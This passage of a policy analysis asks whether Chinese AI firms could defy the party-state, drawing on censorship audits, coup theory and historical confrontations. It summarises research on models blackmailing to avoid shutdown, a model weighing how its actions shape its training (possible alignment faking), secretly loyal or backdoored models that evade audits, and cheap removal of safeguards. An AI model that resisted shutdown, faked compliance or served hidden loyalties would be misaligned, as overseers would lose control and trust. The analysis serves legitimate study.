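Officials also run their own tests. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* summarises a 2024 Financial Times report that the CAC was questioning models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others, often about Xi Jinping. An employee of one Hangzhou company said that passing took months of trial and error. Some companies built software that replaced a bad answer while the chatbot was still giving it. ByteDance was reportedly among the best at this, and a Fudan University laboratory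 rated its chatbot 66.4% compliant, compared with 7.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Developers have a good deal of influence over the tests. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. The standard also suggests that a developer collect questions that provoke risky answers and train the model on them. If the developer uses similar questions in its assessment, a good score may show only that the model has learned to answer that kind of question.

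Some of the censorship comes from a filter outside the model, which a firm can switch off. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a 2025 audit, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's own service, and for some of them the service returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk". But R1's weights also contain censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found it in several languages and in smaller models trained on R1's answers.

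### Avoiding a topic, holding a value and obeying the state

A chatbot that won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown may have learned only to avoid that topic. A model that held Party values more generally would apply them even when no sensitive keyword appeared. If asked to design a school curriculum, it might give the Party's leadership a central place without being told to. But to stop a defection, the model would have to refuse an order from its own developer because the state objected. None of the 31 risks in the standard concerns such refusals.

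Political training seems to affect more than the topics it targets. Wang describes a Ugandan chatbot, built by further training Alibaba's Qwen-3, that repeated Beijing's views on China and also softened criticism of Uganda's government. It may have learned to defer to governments in general. But softening criticism of a government is very different from being willing to report its owner to the police.

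Training models to uphold general Party values might even help a founder defect. The founder could tell the firm's AI systems that American spies had broken into the ministry's network, and that hiding the best model was therefore patriotic. The systems would have trouble checking this because nearly everything they saw would come from the firm. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems usually have less context than people do and are easier to fool with false accounts of recent events.

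### Why the developer can undo the training

The developer could even more simply use a model without the political training. Most of that training comes after the model has learned from a huge amount of text, and the firm can keep a copy from the earlier stage. The CAC's rules also don't apply to a model the firm uses only for its own research, so the model most useful for defecting may never need political training.

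Outsiders who have only the finished weights face a harder job, but they have made a lot of progress. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 960 questions on 12 subjects that Chinese models censor. They picked questions that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered especially badly and tested two Qwen3 models on 90 of them. An uncensored American model supplied more than 1,500 facts that a truthful answer might contain.

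The smaller Qwen3 model gave 26% of these facts over ten attempts at each question, and 73% after further training on examples of honest answers. The examples had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so the model must already have contained the facts. Even training on ordinary chat examples made its answers more truthful. The researchers also got more truthful answers without any training, by putting 16 factual questions and answers before the sensitive question. This worked on much larger models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba too, though no method removed every falsehood.

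The researchers chose questions that often produced lies, so the percentages would be different for an ordinary set. But the experiment shows that the censorship was shallow. When the researchers asked the censored models to judge their own answers as if another model had written them, the models did nearly as well as the uncensored one.

Other safeguards are also cheap to remove. The US House Homeland Security Committee reported in November 2026 that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model for a few thousand dollars of compute. A developer that knew exactly how it had trained its model could probably do it for less.

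Some observers think political content is more durable. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the weights still reflect the approved training data after researchers remove the basic filters. Wang adds that some foreign companies tried to remove pro-Party bias from a DeepSeek model and failed. Such bias matters to a company that wants a neutral chatbot, but evasive answers about Tiananmen would hardly hinder a founder who wanted help hiding a model from a ministry.

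### An unintended effect on code

Political training can also change a model's behaviour in ways that probably nobody intended. The American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, such as who the customer was or where it was based. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 121 such variations. The researchers ran each task five times with each variation, for a total of

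50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 requests.

The researchers used the raw weights, so DeepSeek's online filters could not affect the results. Another AI model graded the code, and it agreed with a human expert on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of the cases they both graded.

When the request had no added detail, 19% of R1's programs had serious security flaws. When it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. R1 wrote 250 programs for each variation of the request, so the difference is about 20 flawed programs. Some of it could be chance, particularly if CrowdStrike chose the most striking of its 121 variations. But CrowdStrike also found statistically significant increases for other mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, often after planning the code in detail.

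CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. It tentatively suggests that political training led R1 to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association then affected unrelated work. If so, the effect could harm the state itself. Many of the industrial control systems in Tibet presumably belong to state-owned companies, whose engineers would get less secure code if they mentioned where they work. A ministry that ordered much stronger loyalty training would have to check for similar side effects in every field where it used the model.

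### How far trained values carry over

The best evidence on whether a developer can teach values that hold in new situations comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, one of the company's older models, in fictional situations that tempted it to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained why resisting was right, the rate fell to 3%.

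Other training examples showed the model giving thoughtful advice to a user who faced an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of the temptation examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

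These results suggest that the Chinese tests encourage the wrong kind of training for producing loyalty. The tests count acceptable answers, so a developer has a strong incentive to train on similar questions. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training could improve a test score without improving behaviour on separate audits, and warned that it makes remaining problems harder to detect. A ministry that wanted loyal models would do better to have developers teach the reasons for loyalty through essays, stories and advice.

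Even that might not be enough. Training on the documents and stories still left a blackmail rate of 19%, although Kutasov and colleagues expect that a larger set would reduce it. Anthropic also wanted its training to work, and tried many versions of the data. A Chinese developer ordered to train its models to disobey their own developer would have good reason to stop at the first version that passed.

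Strong values could also make a model harder to retrain. Højmark and Newman, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, noticed this possibility while testing Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), they report that the model occasionally reasoned that its actions might become training material and shape later models, and took this into account when deciding what to do, although nothing in the tests had mentioned training. OpenAI has described similar reasoning in one of its internal models.

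A model that reasons this way could behave well during training to keep its goals from changing, and then pursue them afterwards. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developer's goals. If a later model did this consistently, a ministry that seized it and tried to retrain it to serve the state might find that it only pretended to obey. The same tendency could help Beijing if the model had learned loyalty to the state first, because the firm would then struggle to change it. But so far researchers have seen only occasional reasoning of this kind, and nothing to suggest that it would stop a developer with full control of the training from changing a model's goals.

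### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to serve one person or group. It would be more dangerous than open disobedience because nobody would know to guard against it. Davidson and colleagues distinguish it from an ordinary backdoor, which makes a model misbehave in response to a few chosen inputs. A secretly loyal model would serve that person or group flexibly, as a human spy does, in situations that nobody had planned for.

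| Whom the model secretly serves | Who might arrange it | Who has the best chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's leaders | The founder, using the firm's AI researchers | Inspectors with full training records, helped by a rival developer |
| A group of officials | An official with an ally inside the firm | The firm's other engineers |
| The Party leadership | A security ministry, through a recruited engineer | The firm |

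The firm has the training data, the code and the best AI tools, so it would be well placed to find a loyalty planted on the Party's behalf. The state would have much more trouble finding one planted by the founder. Davidson and colleagues expect auditors to miss such loyalties if their AI is weaker than the firm's or if the firm keeps training data from them. They recommend auditing the data and the training code as well as the model, because planting a loyalty may take unusual training that stands out in the records.

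"AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, says it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing, because of the technical work involved. This protection could disappear if AI did the research. A founder could tell the firm's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could do the same to the next, without any engineer seeing the instruction.

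The Chinese standard requires developers to inspect their models for backdoors regularly and to deal with any they find. But the assessor checks only that the developer has a method and has kept records of using it, which is little protection against a developer that plants a backdoor itself. Asking the model more questions would not help much either, because a backdoor that responded to one prompt in 100,000 would have about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 random prompts. A model secretly loyal to its developer might also recognise the test. OpenAI has found that models sometimes reason at length about whether they are in a test and what it rewards, so an answer that upholds Party values could just be a guess at what the inspector wants.

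### A check inside the system

If trained values did generalise well, the state could gain informants inside the firm. Automated research would let a founder do without the engineers who might otherwise talk to the police, but AI systems loyal to the state could report defiance instead. They would have access to every file and instruction, and they would have no shares or jobs to lose. That would raise p in the earlier inequality, the chance that the state notices defiance in time.

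Starting early might help. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. Censorship already passes between models. Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3 became less truthful after training on DeepSeek's answers to ordinary chat questions. If Beijing had developers build loyalty into their models now, while the developers still obey it, some of that loyalty might survive in later models that the state could no longer examine.

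But a million copies of one model are a less reliable safeguard than 50 engineers. A founder who wanted the engineers to keep quiet would have to persuade every one of them, and any of them might refuse. The copies all have the same weights, so a founder who managed to retrain one could replace all the others with it overnight.

To prevent this, the state would need to control how the firm changed its models. Inspectors would have to track each model from its training data to its final weights. They could then record a hash of the approved file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. They could check this hash against the files on the firm's machines, but they would need to know about every machine.

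The firm's normal work would make these checks difficult. Its researchers constantly retrain models and compare the results, and they might produce hundreds of versions before one was good enough to release. If inspectors had to approve every version, research could move only as fast as they worked. If experimental versions were exempt, the founder could use one of those to defect.

The inspectors would also need a convincing test of loyalty, in which the developer orders the model to deceive the state and the model cannot tell the order from a real one. Nobody has published such a test for a Chinese model. The science of how training shapes a model's traits is also young. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which proposes a way to measure what makes some traits more common during reinforcement learning, notes that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject.

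A state that could do all this would have inspectors at every training run and a list of every chip, so it would probably find a secret model without help from the firm's AI. Loyal AI systems would be most useful between inspections, or after a founder had started to shut the inspectors out.

Officials would still have to decide whose orders a loyal model should follow. The CAC might tell it to block a release that the Ministry of Commerce had approved, or the Ministry of State Security might tell it to keep a flaw secret from the company that runs the power grid. The twelve core socialist values include no rule for whose orders should prevail, so somebody would have to write one. Whoever wrote it would gain power over the other officials as well as over the firm.

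## Could an AI-rich firm ally with a faction inside the party-state?

An official who decided whose orders a firm's models obey could use the models against other officials, perhaps with the founder's help. A firm that defied the state alone would have no police or troops, no courts to approve what it did, and no claim to govern. A minister or general could supply some of these. In return, the firm could offer forecasts, plans or hacking that the ally's rivals could not match. The founder would still formally be following orders from one part of the state.

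There is no public evidence of such an alliance in China, only records of older ties between businessmen and politicians, some facts about who backs which developer, and theories about how rulers fall.

Most such alliances would seek protection, which is much easier to achieve than a coup. An ally in a security ministry could classify the firm's best model as a state secret and keep other ministries' inspectors away from it. In the earlier inequality, this would lower p, the chance that the rest of the state notices defiance. An ally senior enough to stop an investigation would lower s, the chance of punishment.

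### How insiders threaten a ruler

Insiders overthrow dictators more often than popular uprisings do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups. Svolik argues that a ruler needs allies to govern but is always tempted to take power from them, and that their only real defence is to threaten to remove the ruler. This threat is weak because allies can't easily tell whether the ruler is cheating them or whether other allies would join a revolt. A ruler who gets away with enough small seizures of power eventually becomes too strong for them to remove.

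A revolt depends on what each person expects the others to do. Singh's *Seizing Power* studies 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. It explains them as coordination games, in which everyone wants to make the same choice as everyone else. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that officers struggle to tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that picking the wrong side is very dangerous.

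A small model shows how this works. Let q be an officer's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed. Joining a successful coup gains the officer g, and joining a failed one costs l. Staying loyal costs k if the coup succeeds and nothing if it fails. The officer joins when

q > l ÷ (g + k + l).

With the illustrative values g = 10, k = 30 and l = 100, the officer needs to be more than 71% sure that the coup will win before joining it. An army full of officers who dislike the ruler will therefore stay loyal if each thinks the others will, but it may change sides within hours if each comes to think the others already have.

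Plotters try to raise q by appearing to have won. A review in Australian Outlook describes how they bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has defected, which Singh calls "making a fact". In one method from the book, which Davidson described to Filan, the plotters call the top commanders together, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for support. Similar tactics work in civilian politics. Orbach (2017) compares Singh's idea to an old joke that the way to win a wavering member of parliament's vote is to surround him with people who insist the result is already settled.

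### What AI could change

A firm's AI would help with some parts of a plot much more than others.

| Step | What the firm's AI might add | What would still be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the plot secret | Planning without aides or staff officers | Every commander the plotters approach might report them |
| Choosing whom to approach | Reading rivals' messages and working out who has a grievance | People hide their views, especially in writing |
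| Making the coup look successful | Forged orders and videos; blocked messages between loyal units | Commanders can check in person or on separate lines |
| Taking the leaders' compound | Little, until machines replace soldiers | Armed guards and the troops around Beijing |

The gain is clearest in secrecy, because a smaller group contains fewer possible informers. Hacking could also shrink the group. *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models as good as Mythos reduce the smallest coalition that could cause serious political disruption. But the post also predicts that other developers will catch up quickly, which would give the leadership's defenders the same tools. A faction would therefore need to act during the months when its partner was ahead.

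The arrest of the Gang of Four shows how much a palace coup in China depends on having armed men in the right place. On 6 October 1976, four weeks after Mao Zedong died, his successor Hua Guofeng and the veteran marshal Ye Jianying had the four leaders, including Mao's widow, arrested in one evening. They needed Wang Dongxing, who commanded the unit that guarded the leadership. The four had great influence over newspapers and radio, but it did not save them. Even an excellent forecasting system would have added little to the plan, which a few men made in private conversation.

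This could change if armies replaced soldiers with machines, though for now soldiers still guard China's leaders. Davidson suggested to Filan that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10% of a military's AI systems, provided the other 90% did nothing during a confused crisis. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

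### Businessmen and fallen leaders

Alliances between Chinese politicians and businessmen have usually involved money and favours, and have ended badly for both. Xu Ming built the Shide conglomerate in Dalian, where Bo Xilai was once mayor. Bo later became Party chief of Chongqing and a candidate for the top leadership. In 2013 a court found that he had taken about 20 million yuan in bribes, mostly from Xu, including a villa in Cannes that Xu paid for, and sentenced him to life in prison. The authorities had detained Xu in March 2012, the month Bo lost his post, and Xu died in prison in 2015.

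A business link to the family of a man who had run the police did not protect Liu Han, a mining tycoon in Sichuan. Chinese media reported that Liu had done business with the son of Zhou Yongkang, who ran China's police, courts and intelligence services as a member of the Party's highest committee until 2012. After Zhou retired, the state executed Liu for murder and gang crimes and jailed Zhou for life.

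In 2017 Liu Shiyu, then head of the securities regulator, accused Bo, Zhou and four other fallen leaders of plotting to seize power. He offered no evidence. The winning side has good reason to call its rivals plotters, so the accusation mainly shows what the leadership fears, or wants officials to fear.

Ant Group is the closest example of a technology firm with political patrons. In February 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that a government inquiry before Ant's cancelled listing had found well-connected people behind layers of investment companies that held its shares. Some had links to families that might challenge Xi. One investor was Boyu Capital, whose founders include Jiang Zhicheng, a grandson of the former leader Jiang Zemin. Another was the son-in-law of Jia Qinglin, who had sat on the Party's top committee. The Journal relied on unnamed officials and advisers. There were also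 public reasons for stopping the listing, including Jack Ma's speech and Ant's thin capital.

Even if the report is right, hoping to profit from a listing does not make an investor a political ally. Nobody has shown that these investors tried to protect Ant from regulators. If anything, their presence seems to have made Xi more suspicious of the company. Such investors also remain common in Chinese technology. Boyu, for example, helped lead Manus's October funding round, and there is no sign that officials objected.

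### City patrons and divided authority

The most visible patrons of AI developers are city governments, which want tax revenue, jobs and a famous local company. Shanghai has put money into StepFun and Pragmatik, and Beijing's city government publicised Moonshot's Kimi K3. Zhipu, which is based in Beijing, took money from state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within a few weeks in March 2025. That gives it backers in four cities, but officials in each have little reason to risk their careers for it.

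A city leader can offer an AI firm land, cheap electricity and help with regulators. The Party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai have usually sat on the Politburo, the Party's council of about two dozen leaders. But city leaders command no troops. Since 2018 the People's Armed Police, the force that handles riots, has answered to the Central Military Commission, and city and provincial governments can no longer deploy it on their own authority.

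Zhou Jiangyong's case shows the danger of relying on a local patron. He was Party secretary of Hangzhou, where Alibaba and Ant are based, until investigators detained him in August 2021. State television alleged that companies had paid his younger brother in return for official favours. It did not name Ant, but the Financial Times found that an Ant subsidiary had invested in one of the brother's businesses. Ant had earlier denied rumours that Zhou's family improperly bought its shares. In 2023 a court gave Zhou a suspended death sentence for taking bribes.

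At the national level, several leaders share authority over AI. Asia Society calls this system "fragmented by design" and says Xi has balanced responsibility for AI among his colleagues instead of giving it all to one of them.

| Leader | Main responsibilities | Bodies involved |
|---|---|---|
| Cai Qi | Internal security, ideology and running Xi's office | The commission above the CAC |
| Ding Xuexiang | Science, technology and economic planning | The Party's science commission; formally the NDRC |
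| He Lifeng | Finance and trade talks with the United States | Informal influence in the NDRC |
| Zhang Guoqing | Industry and state-owned assets | The industry ministry and the agency over state companies |

The army has its own channel to Xi through the Central Military Commission, which he chairs. There is no sign that any of these leaders has sought a private arrangement with a developer. The division may give each of them a reason to want one, because whoever understood frontier models best could shape Xi's view of the models. It also gives their colleagues a reason to expose one.

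No single patron could protect a firm from every other part of the party-state. Asia Society notes that higher-ranking bodies can intervene in the commerce ministry's sensitive cases. The NDRC did so with Manus, so an ally in the commerce ministry would have been of limited use to the company.

### The purge of the army

A firm would gain much more from an ally who commands troops than from one who controls a budget, but generals have become very risky allies. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Wang Chunning, who commanded the armed police. In January 2026 it announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the other vice-chairman and long Xi's closest military ally, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of joint staff. Xinhua announced their expulsion from the Party and the army on 21 September. Lianhe Zaobao's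 *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026) reports that the Party's October plenum confirmed the expulsion of 16 military figures, including Zhang and Liu.

The Central Military Commission had seven members when its term began in 2022. By the end of August 2026 only two were still active, one of them Xi, according to AsiaOne. A firm that had picked one of the other six at random as its protector would have had a five-in-six chance of losing that protector in less than four years.

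The survivor, Zhang Shengmin, led the purges. *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright 2026) cites a New York Times report that he has since joined the Politburo. The army's office for finding useful commercial technology has also been affected. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences dropped Liu Guozhi, who ran the office until 2021, from its list of members, but Asia Society finds that the office's local teams have kept working.

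The purges could mean that Xi is strong or that he feels threatened. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) mostly think the purges have strengthened his control, partly because he also removed the fallen generals' protégés. The army's newspaper accused Zhang and Liu of undermining the Party's absolute leadership over the military, which is a political charge as well as a criminal one. In Svolik's terms, a ruler who can remove his closest military ally without provoking a revolt has probably become too strong for his colleagues to threaten. But purges also leave behind officers who have lost a patron or expect to be purged next, and these officers have less to lose by listening to an offer. In the model above, an officer who expects punishment anyway has a smaller l, the extra loss from joining a coup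 that fails. If l falls from 100 to 20, the officer needs to be only 33% sure of success.

### The dispute over Zhipu

Evidence about Chinese developers' ties to the army is thin and contested. A June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review found no sign of deep military involvement by Chinese laboratories, and contrasted them with Anthropic, whose engineers work inside the US National Security Agency. A joint report by US House committees in November reached a different conclusion about Zhipu.

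According to the report summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), people associated with the 1st Bureau of the army's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understand the bureau to handle cyber espionage and electronic warfare, and had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between it and the company. They did not say what the visitors discussed.

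The report also cites army purchasing notices. In one from October 2024, the army sought Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network. A July 2026 notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A request from May listed models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, all to run on a network with no internet connection.

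These notices are good evidence that the army wants Chinese models, but weak evidence that developers help it. The army could run DeepSeek's open weights on its own machines without DeepSeek knowing. The visits to Zhipu are stronger evidence because they involved in-person contact. Officers might have come to plan joint work, to ask for technical support or to warn the company about foreign hackers.

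Other American claims also suggest that Chinese technology firms have ties to the army or intelligence services, but they are not conclusive. The Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu in January 2025, saying its research helped modernise the army, which Zhipu disputed. AFP's *Pentagon says Alibaba, Baidu and other tech firms aiding China's military* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department named both companies in June. Seyfferth (2026), on the German site Dr. Web, summarises a Bloomberg report that four Zhipu founders once worked on a project part-funded by an institute that Britain's MI5 considers close to Chinese intelligence. University scientists often share research grants, so this is weak evidence of whom the founders would support in a political crisis.

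The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. The Cairo Review denied deep involvement, which a few visits would not amount to, and its essay appeared before the most recent visit. The committees were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, so they had a motive to present the visits as important. But the House Homeland Security Committee lists a classified annex in the report's contents, so the committees may have had better evidence than they published. On the public record, Zhipu probably has some contact with the Cyberspace Force, but how close that contact is remains unknown.

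Close contact between the bureau and Zhipu would suggest a faction only if the bureau were hiding from Xi what it learned or using Zhipu's help against other officials, and the committees claimed neither. If the bureau's commanders visited Zhipu on orders from the Central Military Commission, the visits were part of the state's ordinary control over a useful company.

### Obstacles to an alliance

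A founder and a senior official would have trouble even meeting in private. The bodyguards of China's top leaders come from a bureau of the Party's General Office, which Cai Qi runs for Xi. Secretaries and drivers also see who visits. AI could help the two communicate without meeting, but it could also help the leadership notice odd patterns in phone records, travel and spending. The leadership can get that AI from several developers.

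The Party's anti-corruption investigators can detain officials for months without access to a lawyer, and they can hold businessmen suspected of bribing them under the same rules. The Straits Times reports that they have investigated millions of people in the bureaucracy since 2012. If an official and a founder formed an alliance, either could win leniency by reporting the other first. That makes an alliance hard to start, because the official has to wonder whether the founder's offer is a test.

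The Party regularly transfers senior local officials, which weakens their local ties. In late 2022 it moved Chen Jining from mayor of Beijing to Party secretary of Shanghai, and brought Yin Li from Fujian to run Beijing. An official who might leave in three or four years can do a company favours, but has little time to build the trust that a conspiracy would need. A founder could keep in touch with a patron who moved on, but the patron would no longer control the city where the firm's staff worked.

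Xi's personal control is the strongest obstacle to such an alliance today, and perhaps the least permanent. He is 73 and has named no successor, and observers expect him to take a fourth term at the Party congress in late 2027. If he died or fell seriously ill, the bodyguards and investigators would still be at work, but they might not agree on whose orders to follow. A firm that could read officials' messages or forge a convincing order would be most valuable then, because officials would be trying to guess which side others would join. The Gang of Four were arrested during such a period, about a month after Mao died in 1976.

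A founder who backed the winning faction might still be under the state's control afterwards. The new ruler would have the same police, courts and travel controls as the old one, and would know from experience that the firm's AI could help unseat a leader.

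## What happened when governments confronted firms or forces they depended on?

In the earlier inequality, p × s × L > G, s is the chance that the state can and will punish a firm, and it falls if the state would struggle without that firm. Beijing has rarely had this problem with a technology company. It could do without Ant Group's new loans for a while, and today it could replace any one of its AI developers with another. Other governments have confronted organisations whose work they could not do themselves, including the East India Company, the Wagner Group, SpaceX and Anthropic. Because these are famous cases and not a random sample, we can use them to learn which kinds of dependence protected an organisation, and for how long, but not how often such organisations win.

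### The East India Company

The East India Company was a London trading company that came to rule much of India. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, one of India's richest provinces. By 1805 it had more than 150,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. The British government had no tax collectors and very few troops in Bengal, and from 1767 it expected £400,000 a year from the Company. It also knew little about what the Company was doing. A letter took about six months to reach Calcutta, so ministers waited about a year for a reply.

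The East India Company became vulnerable when it ran out of money. In 1772, after a famine in Bengal, heavy military spending and a credit crisis in London, it asked the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year but also passed the Regulating Act, which made the directors show ministers their correspondence from India on revenue, war and administration. The act also put a governor-general, Warren Hastings, and four councillors in charge in Calcutta. Three of the councillors came from Britain, and for two years they regularly outvoted Hastings. Ministers had traded money for information and votes on the council, much as Chinese officials could trade approval of a share listing for reports on training runs.

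The Company had friends in Parliament and at court, and in 1783 it helped to defeat a bill that would have handed its government of India to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The king then dismissed the ministry that had proposed the bill. But eight months later, in 1784, the new prime minister, William Pitt, set up a Board of Control that could read and change the Company's orders on civil and military matters. When the directors refused to pay for four regiments that the government wanted to send to India, Parliament passed a law in 1788 to make them pay.

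Parliament renewed the East India Company's charter about every twenty years and could set new terms each time. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on most Indian trade in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. In 1857 much of the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and the next year the Crown took over the government of India.

The process took 85 years, during which the Company's army and territory grew enormously. It remained dependent on the state because its wars of conquest were expensive and left it needing more loans and more royal troops. A developer with decisive AI capability, however, might earn enough never to need a loan. The Company also operated on another continent, whereas the Chinese police could easily reach a developer in Hangzhou.

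When the Crown took over, it kept most of the Company's officials and remaining Indian regiments. But many of the Company's European soldiers objected that the government had transferred them like property, without asking them or paying them a new enlistment bounty, and about 10,000 chose to go home. Britain could replace them from its regular army, but a ministry that took over an AI laboratory might not be able to replace a similar share of the researchers.

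### The Wagner mutiny

The Wagner Group was a private army that fought for Russia in Syria, Ukraine and several African countries. Its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, recruited tens of thousands of convicts and used them in the high-casualty assaults that captured the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut in May 2023. The regular army was short of infantry for such attacks. Wagner also let Moscow deny its own involvement in Africa.

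On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's control of his men. He refused. On 23 June he accused the ministry of attacking his camps, and by the next morning his fighters had occupied the headquarters in Rostov-on-Don from which the army ran much of the war. A separate column drove towards Moscow and shot down several military aircraft. President Vladimir Putin called the mutiny treason and promised to punish it. That evening Prigozhin, who said his men were 200 kilometres from the capital, turned them back under a deal arranged by Alexander Lukashenko, the ruler of Belarus.

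Prigozhin said he had stopped to avoid shedding Russian blood. He also had little prospect of winning. Many units along the road did not resist him, but no senior commander joined him, and General Sergei Surovikin, whom many considered his ally, publicly told Wagner's fighters to go back. Officers who are waiting to see which side will win can let a column pass, but they won't help it take a defended city. Wagner also depended on the state for money and ammunition. Putin said afterwards that the state had paid it about 86 billion roubles in a year, and Prigozhin had no other source of tank shells.

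Under the deal, the authorities dropped the charges, and Wagner's men could join the regular forces, go home or move to Belarus. Putin met Prigozhin and his commanders in the Kremlin five days later. By 12 July the defence ministry had collected more than 2,000 pieces of Wagner's equipment. On 23 August, two months after the mutiny began, Prigozhin died in a plane crash with Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin. Western officials suspected an assassination, which the Kremlin denied. The ministry then took over much of Wagner's work in Africa.

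If the Kremlin did kill Prigozhin, it waited two months after his mutiny, until it had his weapons and could replace him. An AI founder who won a concession from Beijing would have reason to fear a similar delay, because officials could use the time to copy the model and hire the staff. But Wagner's skills were much easier to replace than a frontier AI developer's, because the defence ministry already had officers who knew how to run an infantry assault.

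### SpaceX and its customers

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has been in a stronger position because its customers had no good substitute. Ukraine learned this when Musk refused it Starlink coverage near Crimea. In September 2022 SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Ukraine's service, which it put at almost $400 million for the next year. Musk dropped the demand within days after it became public, but by June 2023 the Pentagon had a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine. As a paying customer, the government could write coverage into the contract, which the recipient of a gift can't do.

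A more direct confrontation followed on 5 June 2025. During a quarrel over a budget bill, President Donald Trump wrote that cancelling Musk's government contracts and subsidies would be the easiest way to save billions. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft immediately. Dragon was the only American vehicle that regularly carried astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's Starliner had returned from its 2024 test flight without its crew, who came home on a Dragon.

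Musk withdrew his threat within hours, and Trump did not carry out his. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most too important to cancel. SpaceX needed the contracts too, since NASA was Dragon's main customer. The quarrel also gave the government a reason to reduce its dependence on SpaceX, and officials at NASA and the Pentagon reportedly urged other companies to speed up work on their own rockets and spacecraft.

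Musk kept his company, his freedom and nearly all his government business after insulting the president in public. Jack Ma's much milder speech led China to halt Ant Group's record share sale. The American government was also protecting a capability it used every few months, and it had astronauts in orbit who needed a way home. A Chinese ministry might come to depend just as heavily on an AI system that ran its cyber defences.

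### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic resembles a Chinese developer with decisive capability more closely than the others do, because the American government wanted the company's AI and could not build anything as good. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship grew. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company got clearance for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

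That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the 1950 Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

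These threats contradict each other, as the judge later noted, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. They make more sense as two ways to use leverage over a supplier whose product the government wants. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and in early March the Pentagon formally applied the supply chain risk label. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had never before given that label to an American company.

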